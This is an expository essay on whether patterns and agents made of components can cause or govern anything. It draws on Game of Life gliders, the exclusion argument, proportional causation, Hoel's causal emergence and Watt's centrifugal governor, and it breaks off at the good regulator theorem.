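The result is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would by chance. The pattern counts as an entity only if the result is positive for every way of dividing it.

The simplest working example has two cells that start on or off at random and then never change. The chance that the first cell is on at two different moments is 1/2, while the product of the separate chances is 1/4. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the cell's states at the two moments form an entity. The chance that both cells are on at the same moment is 1/4, which is also the product of the separate chances. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the two cells do not form an entity, as we would hope, since they have nothing to do with each other.

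Biehl and colleagues could not check whether a glider meets their definition of an agent. A straightforward calculation would need about 10³⁰ petabytes of storage even for a seven-by-seven grid followed for three steps. The definition gives sensible results in tiny systems, but nobody has used it to find anything we would already have called an agent.

Randall Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, started from the glider instead and worked out everything that can happen to it. He counts the ring of cells around the glider as part of it, because the glider falls apart unless those cells are off. The 24 cells just outside this ring can be on or off in 16,777,216 combinations, and Beer tried them all. More than 99 per cent of them (16,683,428) destroy the glider whichever of its two basic shapes it is in.

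The 93,788 surroundings that the glider can survive fall into six classes, according to what it turns into. Some leave it on its course, and others turn it round. One class changes the direction of a glider of the first shape but destroys one of the second, so the outcome depends on the glider's state as well as its surroundings. Most gliders that survive the first step don't last long. In an otherwise empty grid, a glider of the first shape survives the first step in 72,440 surroundings, the second step in 4,458, and more than ten steps in only 2,241.

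Beer used these results to build a second rule, which gives a glider's next state from its current state and the class of its surroundings. Unlike the cell rule, which applies everywhere, this rule applies only where there is a glider. It follows entirely from the cell rule, but we can use it to predict what a glider will do without looking at the cells again.

### Do the cells do all the work?

On the pattern view, premise 2 of the dilemma is false, because a glider is neither one more cell nor something that acts on the grid from outside. The glider soon leaves all its original cells behind, so it can't be identical to any fixed set of them, and therefore it isn't just a large component made of small ones.

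We still need to know whether a glider makes a difference to anything. Every cell would have gone on and off in exactly the same way if nobody had ever thought of gliders. Biehl and Polani (2017) fully accept this in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, where they say that no pattern can make anything happen beyond what the system's mechanisms make happen anyway.

They therefore define action by unpredictability instead. We don't call a sunrise an action, because we understand it and can predict it. On their definition, a pattern acts at a given moment if a different pattern could have occupied the same cells, with the same surroundings, and been different at the next step. We then couldn't have predicted what happened from the surroundings alone. In the simple case where the agent always occupies the same variables, this means that knowing the current state of its environment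 still leaves some uncertainty about the agent's next state.

This is a good way to say that the environment doesn't control something, but it seems much too broad as a definition of action. A glider going the other way could occupy the same patch of an empty grid, so even a lone glider would be acting all the time. Biehl and Polani admit that random events could also qualify, and they leave the job of excluding them to a future account of goals or a better choice of patterns. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) instead traces the causes of a simulated creature's movements back through its network, and measures how much comes from its internal nodes and how much from its sensors.

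Dennett thinks patterns have causal powers, and that people doubt this because their idea of causation is too simple. He asks us to imagine a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. It would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York would come to believe lunch was free. Changing the colour of the letters would matter much less than changing what they mean. So to predict or explain the crowd, we should look at people's beliefs.

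Dennett also says that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power. That doesn't follow, since a barometer predicts storms without causing them. But he adds that we can test for a causal power by intervening, and a glider passes that test. If a glider is heading for an eater and we shift the glider twenty cells to one side, it misses the eater.

We shifted the glider by switching cells on and off, so the cells made the difference, but it doesn't follow that the glider made none. Of the surroundings that Beer tested, 34,816 have exactly the same effect on a glider of the first shape, so an explanation that lists every cell will consist mostly of details that didn't matter. This is a reason to explain things in terms of gliders. Some measures of causation imply that the higher level also has causal power of its own, but it takes more argument to show that.

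Rejecting premise 2 also leaves premise 3 in place. The chess-playing galaxy follows the cell rule at every step, so anyone who thinks governing means starting a causal chain will say it governs nothing. A defender of Dennett has to reject that idea of governing too. She can point out that the galaxy would have moved a different piece if the position had been different, and that this is most of what we want from a chess player.

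### Too many patterns

Dennett's standard for being real is very easy to meet. Biehl and colleagues found eight entities in two unchanging cells followed for three moments, because any two moments of one cell form an entity, and so do all three. Entities can overlap, and one can be part of another. Beer's approach has a similar problem. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports that he found gliders satisfy the conditions for autopoiesis, the self-production that some biologists think defines life. But so does a block, a square of four cells that stay on for ever.

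Dennett isn't worried by large numbers of patterns. He invents one himself, the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. It has the same metaphysical status as a centre of gravity, but nobody has any use for it. A pattern can also be real without being an agent, like the bars in his frames. By his standard, we should call something an agent only if the intentional stance helps us predict it. This excludes the block and probably the glider too. Saying that the glider wants to go south-east and believes that the way is clear wouldn't help us predict anything that we didn't already know from its speed and direction. The chess player qualifies because, without talking about its goals, we would have to study its program or its cells to predict its moves.

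A more serious version of the worry is that, with a complicated enough codebook, we could interpret any random flickering as a game of chess. Dennett has the materials for an answer in a footnote about his frames. Sending someone the single letter F instead of 900 dots saves nothing if every possible frame must have a name, because the names would then need to be 900 bits long. In the same way, we should count the length of the codebook as part of the description. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse, whose argument Geometry Matters summarises, turns this into a stricter test, in which the more complex the interpretation a pattern needs, the less real it is likely to be. This seems right to me as a repair of Dennett's view, but it makes being an agent a matter of degree.

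### Who chooses the pattern?

By Dennett's standard, a pattern can exist without anybody noticing it. If we wrote out one of his noisier frames as a string of letters and digits, we would probably never spot the bars, but they would still be there. Creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that we miss. He contrasts this with astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere, though people have made money by selling those patterns, not by betting on them.

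The observer has a larger part in choosing between patterns. Suppose Jones and Brown now use different accounts of a woman's beliefs and desires to predict what she will do. Both are usually right. When they disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster, sometimes Jones is right and sometimes Brown is, and neither can find a way to improve his account. Dennett says there may then be no further fact about which account gives her real beliefs, even if they disagree about whether she will kill herself. Examining her brain just beforehand would show what she was about to do, but then they would be using the physical stance.

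This is the hardest part of Dennett's view to accept. If Ella orders the lobster because she wants to celebrate, it should be true that she wants to celebrate, whichever account we find convenient. He could reply that most pairs of accounts aren't so evenly matched, and that we can refute many bad ones because their defenders have to invent stranger and stranger beliefs to explain what she does.

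Even for a glider, the number of states depends partly on how the observer counts. Beer counts 16 because he distinguishes the directions a glider can face and its mirror images. A glider cannot detect which way it is facing, so he suggests that from its own point of view there are only two states, and the six classes of surroundings reduce to four. But once we have decided what to count, the rule alone determines which surroundings destroy the glider.

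## A pigeon that pecks at red: causes at a higher level

Anyone who shifts a glider switches cells on and off, and anyone who changes a man's wish for coffee changes something in his brain. If the change in his brain is enough to keep his hand on the table, it is hard to see what the change in his wish contributes. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used this worry to argue that mental states cause nothing unless they are physical states.

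List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, apply the argument to an experiment on monkeys. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded individual neurons in a region of the brain that encodes plans to reach for things. From the neurons' firing rates, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average rate, so many different firing patterns can realise the same intention. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, a particular pattern N realises this intention, and the monkey reaches. Kim would argue as follows:

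1. The intention supervenes on N but is not identical to it, because other patterns could have realised the same intention.
2. By causal closure, the reach has a sufficient physical cause, and the obvious candidate is N.
3. If a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it also causes that effect.
4. So the intention did not cause the reach.

The argument needs step 3, the exclusion principle, because closure alone allows a physical effect to have a second cause that isn't physical. Defenders of the principle usually appeal to the rarity of overdetermination. Two gunmen may shoot a man at the same instant, so that either bullet would have killed him, but they think it would be astonishing if every deliberate movement had two sufficient causes in the same way. Himmelreich reports Karen Bennett's reply that causes at different levels don't overdetermine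 their effects like this. The gunmen act independently, whereas the monkey couldn't have been in state N without having the intention.

Like the general argument for the error view, the principle threatens the claim that neurons are causes, because N supervenes on the states of ions. This gives us reason to suspect the principle, but doesn't show what is wrong with it.

### Red and scarlet

Sophie the pigeon has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. Her trainer holds up a scarlet card and she pecks. Did she peck because the card was red or because it was scarlet? According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Stephen Yablo, who invented the example in 1992, thought "red" was the better answer and "scarlet" was actually false. "Scarlet" is too specific, because it suggests she would have ignored a crimson card. Yablo called the redness proportional to its effect, meaning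 just specific enough to account for the peck.

The exclusion principle implies the opposite, that the card's redness does not cause the peck, because being scarlet is sufficient for the peck and redness supervenes on the exact shade. Few people will accept this conclusion about pigeons, and List and Menzies think we shouldn't accept the parallel conclusion about monkeys.

They explain Yablo's judgement by the idea that causes make a difference to their effects, which they define with two conditionals. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if

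- if F were present, G would be present, and
- if F were absent, G would be absent.

"Red" passes both tests. If the card were red, Sophie would peck, and if it weren't, she wouldn't. "Scarlet" passes the first but fails the second, because a card that wasn't scarlet might be crimson, and she would still peck.

One conditional rules out causes that are too general, and the other rules out causes that are too specific. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. "He took more than 50 mg" isn't specific enough to be the cause, since 100 mg wouldn't have cured him. "He took exactly 150 mg" is too specific, since 200 mg would have cured him as well. "He took at least 150 mg" satisfies both conditionals.

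The first conditional can rule out a candidate cause only if List and Menzies depart from the standard theory of such statements. On that theory, which is David Lewis's, "if F were present, G would be present" is true when G holds in the possible situations with F that are most similar to the actual one. No other situation is as similar to the actual one as it is to itself, so the conditional is automatically true whenever F and G are both actually present, and "more than 50 mg" would count as the cause of the recovery. List and Menzies avoid this by treating slightly different situations as just as similar to the actual one as it is to itself.

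The monkey's intention passes both tests, because the monkey reaches if it has the intention and doesn't if it lacks it. N fails the second test, because if that exact pattern had been absent, another would probably have realised the same intention and the monkey would still have reached. So the intention caused the reach, and N was sufficient for the reach but didn't cause it.

Kim wouldn't have accepted this as a refutation. He meant causation as production, in which a cause generates its effect, and he thought this was a stronger relation than dependence. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained production clearly. If it means only that the cause guarantees the effect, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to get pregnant. Kim's defenders could say instead that production is a physical process that carries energy from cause to effect. This would rule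 out the pill and favour neurons over intentions, but it would also rule out many ordinary causes. For example, when somebody decides to let the telephone ring, the decision is why nobody answers it, even though the person sends no energy to the telephone.

### When the lower level wins

Suppose Sophie had learned to peck only at scarlet. "Red" fails the first conditional, because a crimson card wouldn't make her peck, but "scarlet" passes both, so the more specific property is the cause. Similarly, if a monkey made some odd movement when and only when N itself occurred, N, rather than the intention, would cause the movement.

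List and Menzies prove a general result about when each level contains a cause. Suppose the intention causes the reach. If the monkey would still have reached after some small change in the firing pattern, the causal relation is realisation-insensitive, and N is not a cause. If every such change would have stopped the reach, the relation is realisation-sensitive, and the intention and N are both causes. The exclusion principle, restated as a claim about difference-making, is therefore true of some systems and false of others. We have to study the brain to find out whether the principle is true there, and if it is, it may rule out N, rather than the intention, as a cause.

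They expect most of the causes we care about to be insensitive, because we rarely call something a cause if small changes in the circumstances would have prevented the effect. Lewis contrasted two cases. In the first, someone is shot at point-blank range, which would kill him under almost any circumstances. In the second, Lewis's letter of recommendation wins a job for one candidate, and the disappointed rival moves to another city, marries there and has grandchildren, who eventually die. Without the letter, those grandchildren would never have existed. But hardly anyone would say that the letter caused their deaths, since so many small changes would have broken the chain of events.

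However, the result depends on which alternatives count as close. Suppose the trainer's box contained only scarlet and green cards. If Sophie's card hadn't been scarlet, it would have been green, and she wouldn't have pecked. "Scarlet" now passes both tests along with "red", though her training and the card she saw are the same. It is odd that the contents of a box she never looked into should help determine what made her peck. This should trouble anyone who hoped proportionality would identify causes independently of any frame, though not people who already agree with Pearl that causal claims are relative to one.

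A bigger problem for the level view is that the neurons' average firing rate passes the same test as the intention. Without the distinctive rate, the monkey wouldn't have had the intention and wouldn't have reached. But the rate is a fact about neurons, so proportionality gives us a reason to ignore which neuron fired when, not a reason to switch from neurons to intentions. A defender of the level view could answer that the rate and the intention are one property with two names, but then the intention isn't distinct from the physical state, and Kim's argument never applied to it. She could also say that animals with quite different brains can share an intention. That is true, but the test concerns what this monkey would have done, and its brain wouldn't have been quite different.

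### The same argument about the man and his intention

The critics who complained that the agent disappears from the standard theory of action had a similar worry about a different pair of levels. Himmelreich puts the man in the place of the intention, and the intention in the place of the firing pattern. We then have three claims that all look true:

- The man's intention caused the cup to be in his hand.
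- The man is distinct from his intention and belongs to a different level.
- The man caused the cup to be in his hand.

If no effect has causes at two levels, at least one of these claims is false.

Philosophers of mind tend to apply the principle upwards, starting from the causal power of neurons and concluding that the mind has none. Melden and Taylor applied it downwards. They were sure that people act, so they concluded that no event inside a person could be the real cause. Philosophers who accept the principle but start from opposite levels will have trouble persuading each other, which Himmelreich suggests may be why the debate seems stuck.

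Since the two problems have the same structure, they also have the same four solutions:

| Claim to reject | Intention and neurons | Man and intention |
|---|---|---|
| The lower-level thing is a cause | The intention causes the reach and the exact firing pattern doesn't (List and Menzies) | Only the man causes the result, as in traditional agent causation |
| The two are distinct and at different levels | Mental states are brain states | The agent is a privileged set of his own attitudes, as for Velleman |
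| The higher-level thing is a cause in the same sense | Mental states cause nothing, or cause in a different way | Agents cause nothing, or cause in a different way |
| Only one level can contain a cause | Both are causes | Both are causes, as Goldman thought |

The third solution is more attractive than it sounds. Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. Pressing a button triggers a doorbell, but the electrician's work is the structuring cause, the reason that pressing the button rings a bell rather than turning on a light. Similarly, the wish for coffee might trigger the reach, while the man is the cause of his acting on that wish rather than on his doctor's advice. Randolph Clarke proposed something close to this in 1993.

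Himmelreich himself explores a version of the first solution, on which the agent is the proportional cause. Suppose the man would have picked up the cup even without wanting coffee, because he was also worried about the ring on the table. His wish then fails the second conditional, and perhaps the man passes it. But the man must also pass the first, and he had been sitting there since eight o'clock without touching the cup. Himmelreich avoids this problem by taking the cause to be the agent at the time of acting. But he thinks of an agent as a bundle of properties, some of them mental, which makes this cause hard to distinguish from the man's state of mind at that moment. A follower of Chisholm will say that the agent has disappeared again.

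The exclusion principle would also rule out the man's intention as a cause of the result, so Himmelreich suggests that each level has its own effects. The man causes the cup to be in his hand, his intention causes a conscious movement, and his neurons cause some further physiological event. He offers this only as a sketch of the theory.

He notes two limits to the comparison. It leaves open whether intentions are events, states or processes, which matters a good deal to philosophers of action. It also treats a person as belonging to a level, and we can't judge whether that is right without knowing what kind of thing a person is. Some defenders of agent causation think it is a mistake to look for agency among mental states at all, so solving the exclusion problem wouldn't answer their objection.

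### Four states or two

A cause either passes List and Menzies' tests or fails them. In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi instead compared levels by degree. They used effective information, which goes back to work by Tononi in 2001 and measures how much setting a system's present state determines its next state.

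Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains how to calculate it. We set the system to each of its n states equally often and record what happens next. Then

EI = (1/n) × the sum, over all states s, of D(next state after setting s ‖ next state overall)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A state adds nothing to the sum if setting it doesn't change what we should expect. A switch that controls a lamp has 1 bit of effective information, while a dimmer with 256 settings, each giving a different brightness, has 8 bits.

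The simplest example of what the three authors found needs only four states. The first three lead at random to one another or back to themselves, and the fourth stays put:

```
              next state
            1    2    3    4
from 1     1/3  1/3  1/3   0
from 2     1/3  1/3  1/3   0
from 3     1/3  1/3  1/3   0
from 4      0    0    0    1
```

If we set each state a quarter of the time, the system will next be in each state a quarter of the time. Setting it to state 1 raises the probability of each of the first three states from 1/4 to 1/3, which is worth log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. States 2 and 3 are worth the same. Setting it to state 4 raises the probability of state 4 from 1/4 to 1, which is worth log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average is

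(0.415 + 0.415 + 0.415 + 2) / 4 ≈ 0.81 bits

We can now group the first three states together as A and call the fourth B. Each always leads to itself. If we set each half the time, setting either one raises the probability that it comes next from 1/2 to 1, which is worth 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit. The coarser description has more effective information than the detailed one, which Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi call causal emergence. The gap widens as we add states to the random group, because the detailed figure falls towards zero while the coarse one stays at 1.

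Hoel explains the gain by splitting effective information into two factors, the size of the set of states and the share of it that makes a difference. The detailed description has four states and could carry 2 bits, but it achieves only 41 per cent of that. The coarse description could carry only 1 bit and achieves all of it. The share falls when a state has unpredictable effects, and also when several states have the same effect. These faults correspond to the ways of failing List and Menzies' tests, except that they come in degrees. An unpredictable cause isn't sufficient for its effect, and a cause with substitutes isn't necessary for it. Grouping can raise effective information even when only the second fault is present. In a network of six logic gates with no randomness, grouping the gates raises it from 2.43 bits to 3.

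Hoel told Quanta Magazine that causal emergence is a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real" (*A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, 2017).

Albantakis and Tononi have developed the idea using another measure, integrated information (Φ). Roughly, a system has a high Φ if its parts constrain one another so much that we can't divide it without losing something. A set of elements with a higher Φ than competing sets counts as a whole, with a border separating it from its surroundings. In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018) grouped several elements into a "black box" and looked only at its inputs and outputs. They showed that a system of such boxes can have a higher Φ than the elements inside them, because the boxes share more inputs and outputs. Albantakis and colleagues then studied a simulated agent with a small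 neural network for a brain and found that its Φ peaked at the level of larger units, not single elements.

This result addresses which components belong to the agent, a question that effective information leaves out. But it comes from one small simulated network. Φ, like effective information, depends on setting a system to all its possible states, so objections to that procedure apply to both measures.

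### Equal chances at which level?

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the probabilities we use at the higher level should follow from those at the lower. Hoel sets each of the four states a quarter of the time, which puts the system in A three-quarters of the time, but he then sets A and B half the time each. If we keep the original probabilities, setting A gives 0.415 bits and setting B gives 2, so the weighted average is 0.81 bits, the same as at the lower level.

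The difference also vanishes if we set state 4 half the time and each of the other states a sixth of the time. The detailed description then has exactly 1 bit, the same as the coarse one. So the two levels differ only because Hoel gives equal chances to the detailed states at one level and to the coarse states at the other.

Hoel's argument for equal chances is the same as the argument for randomised trials. If we want to know what a drug does, it doesn't matter how many people happen to take it, and we should give it and the placebo to similar groups of people. This is a good argument against weighting the states by how often the system visits them on its own. But it doesn't settle whether to give equal chances to the four states or to the two groups of states. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, reports the complaint that we have no empirical basis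 for preferring a uniform distribution to any other.

In his other defence, Hoel compares a system to a telephone line, with interventions as the messages sent and effects as the messages received. Claude Shannon showed that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry information reliably, called its capacity, and that a sender needs a suitable code to reach it. For Hoel, a higher-level description is such a code. The comparison supports Aaronson as much as Hoel, because a good code lets us use a line's whole capacity but doesn't increase it. The capacity of the four-state system is 1 bit, and we have just reached it by using state 4 more often, without grouping any states.

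A later reply is that the effect doesn't depend on Hoel's choice of measure. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) accepts Aaronson's point about overall effective information when the probabilities come from the system's normal behaviour. But effective information is an average over individual transitions, and with these probabilities some transitions still gain from grouping, and other measures also show gains. *Consilience in Causation* reports causal emergence in more than a dozen measures from different fields, and finds effective information the most conservative of those it examines.

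This shows that the effect doesn't depend on one formula. But according to the same article, the measures agree because grouping can make transitions more predictable and reduce overlap between their effects, and each of these changes increases the score on all the measures. Agreement among a dozen such measures therefore won't persuade someone who doubts that these features amount to extra causal power.

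### Turning a card red without making it any shade of red

Setting a system to A requires setting it to state 1, 2 or 3. Hoel defines an intervention on a group of states as an average of interventions on its members. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) does the same, spreading the lower-level interventions evenly over the group. A critic can say that these are all experiments on the components, and that we have merely described the results together.

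Sophie's trainer has the same difficulty. He can't hold up a card that is red but no particular shade of red. But he can test whether redness makes her peck by showing her many shades of red. She pecks at all of them, which is good evidence that the particular shade doesn't matter, even though he never intervenes on redness alone. So we can test a higher-level cause through its lower-level realisations, provided that they all have the same effect.

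When the states in a group have different effects, averaging over them can mislead. Suppose A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads back to itself. We group A and B as "early" and call C "late". Half the early states lead to an early state, so the coarse model gives an early system a one-in-four chance of still being early after two steps. The true chance is zero, because A and B both reach C by then. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* raises the general problem that grouping states and then running the system can give a different answer from running the system and then grouping.

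*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) accepts a grouping only if the higher level closely reproduces the grouped lower-level behaviour, and if a higher-level state can stand in for the lower-level states it summarises. Hoel's four-state system passes the first test perfectly, because A never turns into B. A similar restriction would be wise for wishes and intentions. "Wondering whether to get up" is a poor candidate for a cause if half of the lower-level states it summarises lead to getting up and half to staying put.

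### Is the gain only in the description?

The deflationary view is that higher-level descriptions are summaries for creatures who can't calculate fast enough. *Emergence as the conversion of information* calls this the null hypothesis of reductionism. On this view, the lower level contains all the information, and a summary can preserve or lose information but can't add any. The survey of the field similarly concludes that Hoel's work on effective information has given us causal explanations but no "genuinely novel causal powers".

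One answer is that predicting something isn't the same as finding its causes. *Quantifying emergent complexity* gives the example of a thermostat in a room. Someone who knew the state of every particle could in principle predict the thermostat's reading, but would have a poor understanding of what caused it. It also argues that most higher-level descriptions are useless. Grouping a computer's logic gates at random, for example, would teach us nothing about how the computer works.

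This answers the charge that higher levels are merely convenient, because the difference between a good grouping and a random one depends on the system, not on us. The first three states in Hoel's example do have the same effects. The detailed table already contains that fact, though, since its first three rows are identical, and the 2013 article itself says that the lower level completely specifies the higher one. We can use effective information to identify and drop distinctions that make no difference, more precisely than we could with Yablo's idea of proportionality. But it doesn't show that anything happens in the four-state system that the table leaves out.

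### Can a whole move its own parts?

A bolder claim is that the state of the whole changes what its components do. This is called downward causation, and Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) give a formal test for it in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*. They count it as downward causation when a feature of the whole predicts a component's next state better than all the components' separate predictions added together.

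A system of just two coins can pass the test. Suppose that at each step we turn the first coin to heads if the two coins currently differ, and to tails if they match. If the coins are equally likely to be heads or tails, knowing only one of them doesn't help us predict the first coin's next position, but knowing whether they match, which is a fact about the pair, lets us predict it perfectly. The test therefore gives the maximum score of 1 bit. Yet nothing at a higher level acts on the coins. Someone who looked at both coins would also predict perfectly, without thinking about the pair as a whole. The test detects that components matter in combination, which is useful to know but doesn't conflict with the claim that the components together determine everything that happens.

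The framework's original test for emergence also tends to miss it in large systems. In a flock, the movements of neighbouring birds provide mostly the same information about the whole. Adding up the predictions from each bird counts this shared information many times, so the whole appears to add nothing. Sas and colleagues correct for the overlap, which helps them detect emergence in simulated and real flocks. They also warn that measures of this kind capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms.

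Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, apply a related measure to neural networks that learn by trial and error. They trained the networks on six simulated tasks, from keeping a pendulum upright to surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The amount of causal emergence in a network's internal activity early in training predicted its final reward better than several standard measures of that activity did. This suggests that the measure tracks something useful, but some other feature of a well-organised network might explain both the emergence and the reward. Ruling that out would require changing the amount of emergence and seeing whether the reward changed with it. Pigozzi and Levin leave such interventions to future work.

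The cosmologist George Ellis defends the general thesis. In *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain*, Ellis (2020) reports an exchange with Carlo Rovelli, who maintains that physics at the smallest scale determines everything that happens, or at least its probability. In Rovelli's best example, two planets look the same, except that chess players on one of them may castle after moving the king. The different rules lead to different games, which looks like top-down influence. Rovelli argues that the rules couldn't differ unless the particles were arranged differently, because players who remember different rules have different synapses.

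Ellis grants this for short periods, while the brain's wiring stays fixed. Over longer periods, he argues, learning changes the wiring by altering the strengths of neural connections, and electrons and ions then move under new constraints. New information also keeps arriving from outside, so the state of someone's brain this morning doesn't determine its state tonight. He concludes that physics makes our thoughts possible but doesn't determine them.

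Ellis is right about the brain on its own, but Rovelli never claimed that a brain was a closed system. When Ellis asks which particles he means, Rovelli says that we must include everything outside the person that affects them. Learning is no exception, since a strengthened connection is a new arrangement of molecules that earlier arrangements caused. Changing constraints don't give Ellis the example he needs, in which two complete physical situations are exactly alike but develop differently because of something at a higher level rather than by chance.

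Rovelli still agrees that higher-level causation is real. Smoking causes cancer, he says, because the arrangements of particles that count as smoking tend to develop into arrangements that count as cancer, while otherwise similar arrangements without the smoking do not. These are List and Menzies' two conditionals, except that his are probabilistic. On this reading, someone can accept everything Rovelli believes about physics and still believe that the monkey's intention caused the reach.

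This removes one reason for thinking that a person made of components can't cause anything, but governing requires more than causing. The redness of the card satisfies both conditionals, yet nobody would say that the card governs the pigeon. The card doesn't register whether Sophie has pecked, and it wouldn't act differently if she hadn't.

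## A steam-engine governor: a controller that is one of the parts

A governor responds to the thing it affects, unlike Sophie's red card. The standard example is James Watt's centrifugal governor, which regulated the speed of steam engines.

Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, describes the problem the governor solved. An engine's speed depends on how much steam it gets and how much work it has to do. If one engine drives several looms and somebody connects another loom, they all slow down. A worker could stand by the steam valve and open it whenever the engine slowed, but he might not react quickly enough.

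The governor regulates the engine's speed automatically. The engine turns an upright spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy ball at the end. If the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards, which raises the arms. The rising arms partly close the steam valve, so the engine gets less steam and slows down. If it slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens again. This is feedback control, in which the difference between the actual and the target state drives the correction.

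In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that thinking might not be computation. He gave an equation for the angle θ between an arm and the spindle:

θ″ = s² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here s is the spindle's speed, l is the arm's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes, and θ″ is the rate at which θ′ changes. On the right-hand side, the s² term represents the spin throwing the ball outwards, the g term represents gravity pulling it back, and the last term represents hinge friction, whose strength is r.

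Once the arm has settled at an angle, θ′ and θ″ are both zero, so the outward throw and gravity must balance. Dividing both terms by sin θ gives

cos θ = g/(l·s²)

For an arm half a metre long, a spindle speed of 5 radians per second gives cos θ = 9.81/12.5 = 0.785, so the angle is about 38°. At 6 radians per second, it is about 57°. Below about 4.4 radians per second, the arms hang straight down. IRIMEE's *TOM Ch 6 Governor*, a chapter on the theory of machines, notes that they also respond poorly at high speeds. Going from 10 to 11 radians per second would raise this arm by only 2°.

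A programmer might design a regulator with one module to measure the engine's speed and another to adjust the steam. According to Weinberger, van Gelder's point was that Watt's governor has no such modules, and that we shouldn't think of it as containing a representation of the speed. The angle of the arms doesn't always match the speed, because while the speed is changing, the angle also depends on how the arms were already moving.

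### A governor that danced

The governor can't keep the engine's speed constant, although many textbooks say it does. When another loom is connected, the engine needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. That requires the arms to stay lower, which they do only if the spindle turns more slowly. Weinberger therefore thinks "matching the supply of steam to the demand" describes the governor better than "fixing the speed".

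If our governor's arms had to drop from 57° to 38° to open the valve far enough for the extra loom, the engine would lose a sixth of its speed. A valve that responded more strongly would reduce the loss, but too strong a response can make an engine unstable. In his 1868 paper *On Governors*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out when this happens.

Maxwell called devices like Watt's "moderators", because they reduce changes in speed without eliminating them. If F is the strength of the regulator, the engine settles at

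speed = normal speed + (driving power − resistance)/F

So a heavier load slows the engine permanently, though only slightly if F is large. Maxwell reserved the word "governor" for machines that return to exactly the same speed. In one that Fleeming Jenkin invented for electrical experiments, a movable part keeps tightening a brake while the machine runs too fast and keeps loosening it while the machine runs too slowly. This part can come to rest only when the speed is right, whatever the load.

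However, when the machine gets back to its normal speed, the brake is still on, so the speed keeps falling. The brake then loosens, and the speed may rise too far. Maxwell showed that these swings die away in Jenkin's governor if

(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

M and B are the moments of inertia of the machine and the movable part, which measure how hard it is to change each one's rotation. F is now the force that each unit of excess speed produces, Y is the drag on the movable part, and G is how much the brake tightens for each unit that this part moves. If M, B, F and Y are all 1, the left side is 2, so the governor is stable only if G is less than 2. Doubling Y raises this limit to 6.

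Maxwell reports that when Jenkin's governor was adjusted to correct the speed more and more rapidly, it eventually began "a dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. The remedy was to add drag, for example by hanging a weight in a thick liquid.

The inequality is a special case of a general condition. A small disturbance to the machine can grow or shrink, with or without oscillating, and each possibility corresponds to a root of an equation. The machine is stable if every root has a negative real part. Maxwell could turn this condition into a complete test only for equations up to the third degree. According to the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Lecture 7*, Edward Routh solved the general problem in 1877, in an essay that won a prize Maxwell helped to judge.

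### Caused at every moment

Maxwell defines a governor as "a part of a machine" that keeps the machine's speed nearly uniform. According to premise 3 of the dilemma, a component does only what its causes make it do, so other things govern it and it does not govern. If so, the part Maxwell describes could not exist.

The first half is true of Watt's governor. The spindle, gravity and friction determine how the arms move, and van Gelder's equation has no term for any further contribution by the arms. But the second half doesn't follow. If we bolt the arms in place and connect another loom, the engine slows down more than it would with the arms free to move. The arms make this difference because of how these causes move them, and they would be useless for regulating the engine if they moved independently of the spindle.

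We have a reason to say that the loop regulates the engine's speed, and not that the engine governs the governor, even though the engine moves the arms as much as the arms control the engine. The speed and the arms respond differently to a change in load. When somebody connects a loom, the arms settle at a new angle while the speed ends up close to where it started. With Jenkin's governor, the speed ends up exactly where it started, and only the position of the brake is different.

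The case also confirms that controlling something differs from intervening on it. Weinberger points out that an intervention on the engine's speed would stop the governor from working. If an outside force held the spindle at a fixed speed, the arms would never move, and the valve couldn't respond to a new loom. Like the woman in the stuffy room, the governor controls something by letting it influence what happens next.

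A sceptic can object that governing requires starting a causal chain, and that engineers use the word loosely. The sceptic then has to explain how a woman controlling her arm differs from a governor controlling an engine. Good answers include that she has reasons, can change her mind, and can aim at something else tomorrow. These are differences between controllers, but having these abilities is not the same as being uncaused, and we would have to ask whether a more complicated arrangement of parts could produce them.

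### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published an article titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". People often cite it as proof that anything that controls its environment well, including a brain, must represent that environment internally. If they are right, van Gelder was wrong about Watt's governor.

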